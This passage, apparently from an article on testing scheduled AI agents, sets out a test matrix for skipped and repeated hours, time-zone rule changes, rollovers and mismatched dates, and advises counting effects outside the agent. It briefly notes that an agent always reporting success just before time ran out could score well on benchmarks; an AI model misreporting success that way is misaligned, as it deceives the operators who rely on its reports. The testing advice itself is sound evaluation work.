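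That run began on 16 March 2026, eight days after clocks went forward in the United States. It included a memory clean-up every night at 02:00. If it had started two weeks earlier and followed New York time, one of those clean-ups would have fallen in the skipped hour.

None of these benchmarks seems to deliberately include a clock change, a new time-zone rule, a clock step or a rollover. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) covers skipped and repeated hours, but it tests models with questions and does not have agents act. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) proposes WaitBench, which comes nearest to what operators need. It would keep the model the same, vary the harness, and deliver events late, early or twice on a simulated clock, then count missed and duplicate wake-ups. So far, only three of its nine groups of scenarios have been piloted, all on a small scale. In one pilot, the component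 that wakes waiting agents missed 3.6% of the wake-ups it should have sent.

### A test matrix for a scheduled agent

Until such a benchmark exists, operators have to write their own tests. For example, an agent in New York might pay approved invoices at 01:30, email a report at 02:30, check an inbox every 20 minutes, and send a customer an invoice on the last day of each month. Its owner wants each payment made exactly once, and a missed report sent late rather than skipped.

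| Boundary | What the test changes | Expected action | Count outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped hour, from 01:55 on 14 March 2027 | Wall clock of the whole machine | Report goes out by 03:30 | 1 report |
| Repeated hour, from 00:55 on 7 November 2027 | Wall clock of the whole machine | Pays on the first 01:30 only; inbox checks continue | 1 payment, 6 checks |
| New zone rule, for 09:00 in Vancouver on 10 November 2027 | Time-zone files, from the release before 2026b to the current one | Start moves from 17:00 to 16:00 UTC | 1 reminder |
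| Clock 55 days fast | Wall clock only | Holds payments, asks, keeps checking the inbox | 0 payments |
| Machine off from 01:00 to 07:00 | Virtual machine | Sends one late report | 1 report |
| Tuesday's copy restored on Friday | Scheduler's records and agent's notes | Finds Wednesday's mail already answered | 0 new replies |
| Month ends, January to March 2027 | Wall clock, in three steps | Invoices on 31 January, 28 February and 31 March | 3 invoices |
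| New Year, 28 December 2026 and 1 January 2027 | Date passed to the labelling code | Labels say 2026, then 2027 | 1 file for each date |
| Leap day, 29 February 2028 | Wall clock of the whole machine | A one-year renewal gets a valid date in 2029 | 1 renewal |
| 30-day wait | Length of the delay; no clock | Nothing runs in the first minute | 0 runs |
| 03:14 UTC on 19 January 2038 | Wall clock of a virtual machine | Files and stored dates stay in 2038 | 1 entry per job |

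The New Year row covers a common formatting mistake that Sophos' *Serious Security* describes. In Java, `yyyy` means the ordinary year, but `YYYY` means the year that the date's week belongs to. The two nearly always agree, but on 28 December 2026 `YYYY` gives 2027 under American week rules, and on 1 January 2027 it gives 2026 under international rules.

Like a watchdog's counts, counts of an agent's effects should come from outside the agent, in this case from the imitation mail and payment services. The system around an agent can also record its results incorrectly. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 jobs that agents on their system had handed to other agents. Three had failed, but the system had marked them as done. Counting effects also keeps the check short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One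 renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

To check that an action happened exactly once, the test compares each count with the expected number and then checks that the item is the right one, since one payment to the wrong supplier also counts as one. The test should keep running for a while after the expected action, or it will miss a duplicate that arrives an hour later. Rows that expect zero need the same care. Maldaner and colleagues included 20 benchmark tasks in which the awaited event never happens, because an agent that always reported success just before time ran out could score well on many of the other tasks.

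Most rows test the scheduler and harness, so a fixed script can replace the model, and one or two runs are enough. Rows where the model decides what to do need many more runs. If an agent passes all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is 3%. Hunt and colleagues recommend flagging any rate based on fewer than about 100 runs as a small sample.

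### When the scheduler and the model have different dates

The matrix needs one more test that changes only the date in the model's context, because moving every clock together cannot show what happens when the layers disagree. For example, the scheduler could correctly start a daily report at 09:00 on Monday 15 March 2027 while the harness gives the model the date Tuesday 16 March. The test should continue until after Tuesday's run.

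The harness should compare the two dates before it calls the model. If they conflict, it should report the conflict and either correct the context or stop the run. The test passes if Monday's report goes out once with Monday's date and Tuesday's report goes out the next day. If the harness doesn't catch the conflict, the model will probably date Monday's report Tuesday. On Tuesday, the agent may then find a report with that day's date, conclude that the work is done and skip it. In that case, a count taken outside the agent will show one report after two days instead of two, although the scheduler started both runs on time.

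Operators should repeat the test with the harness's check switched off to see what the model does by itself. They could also try a date that is a year old, like the one Cursor gave its agent, and add a payment due on the false date but not on the true one. The payment service should then receive nothing.
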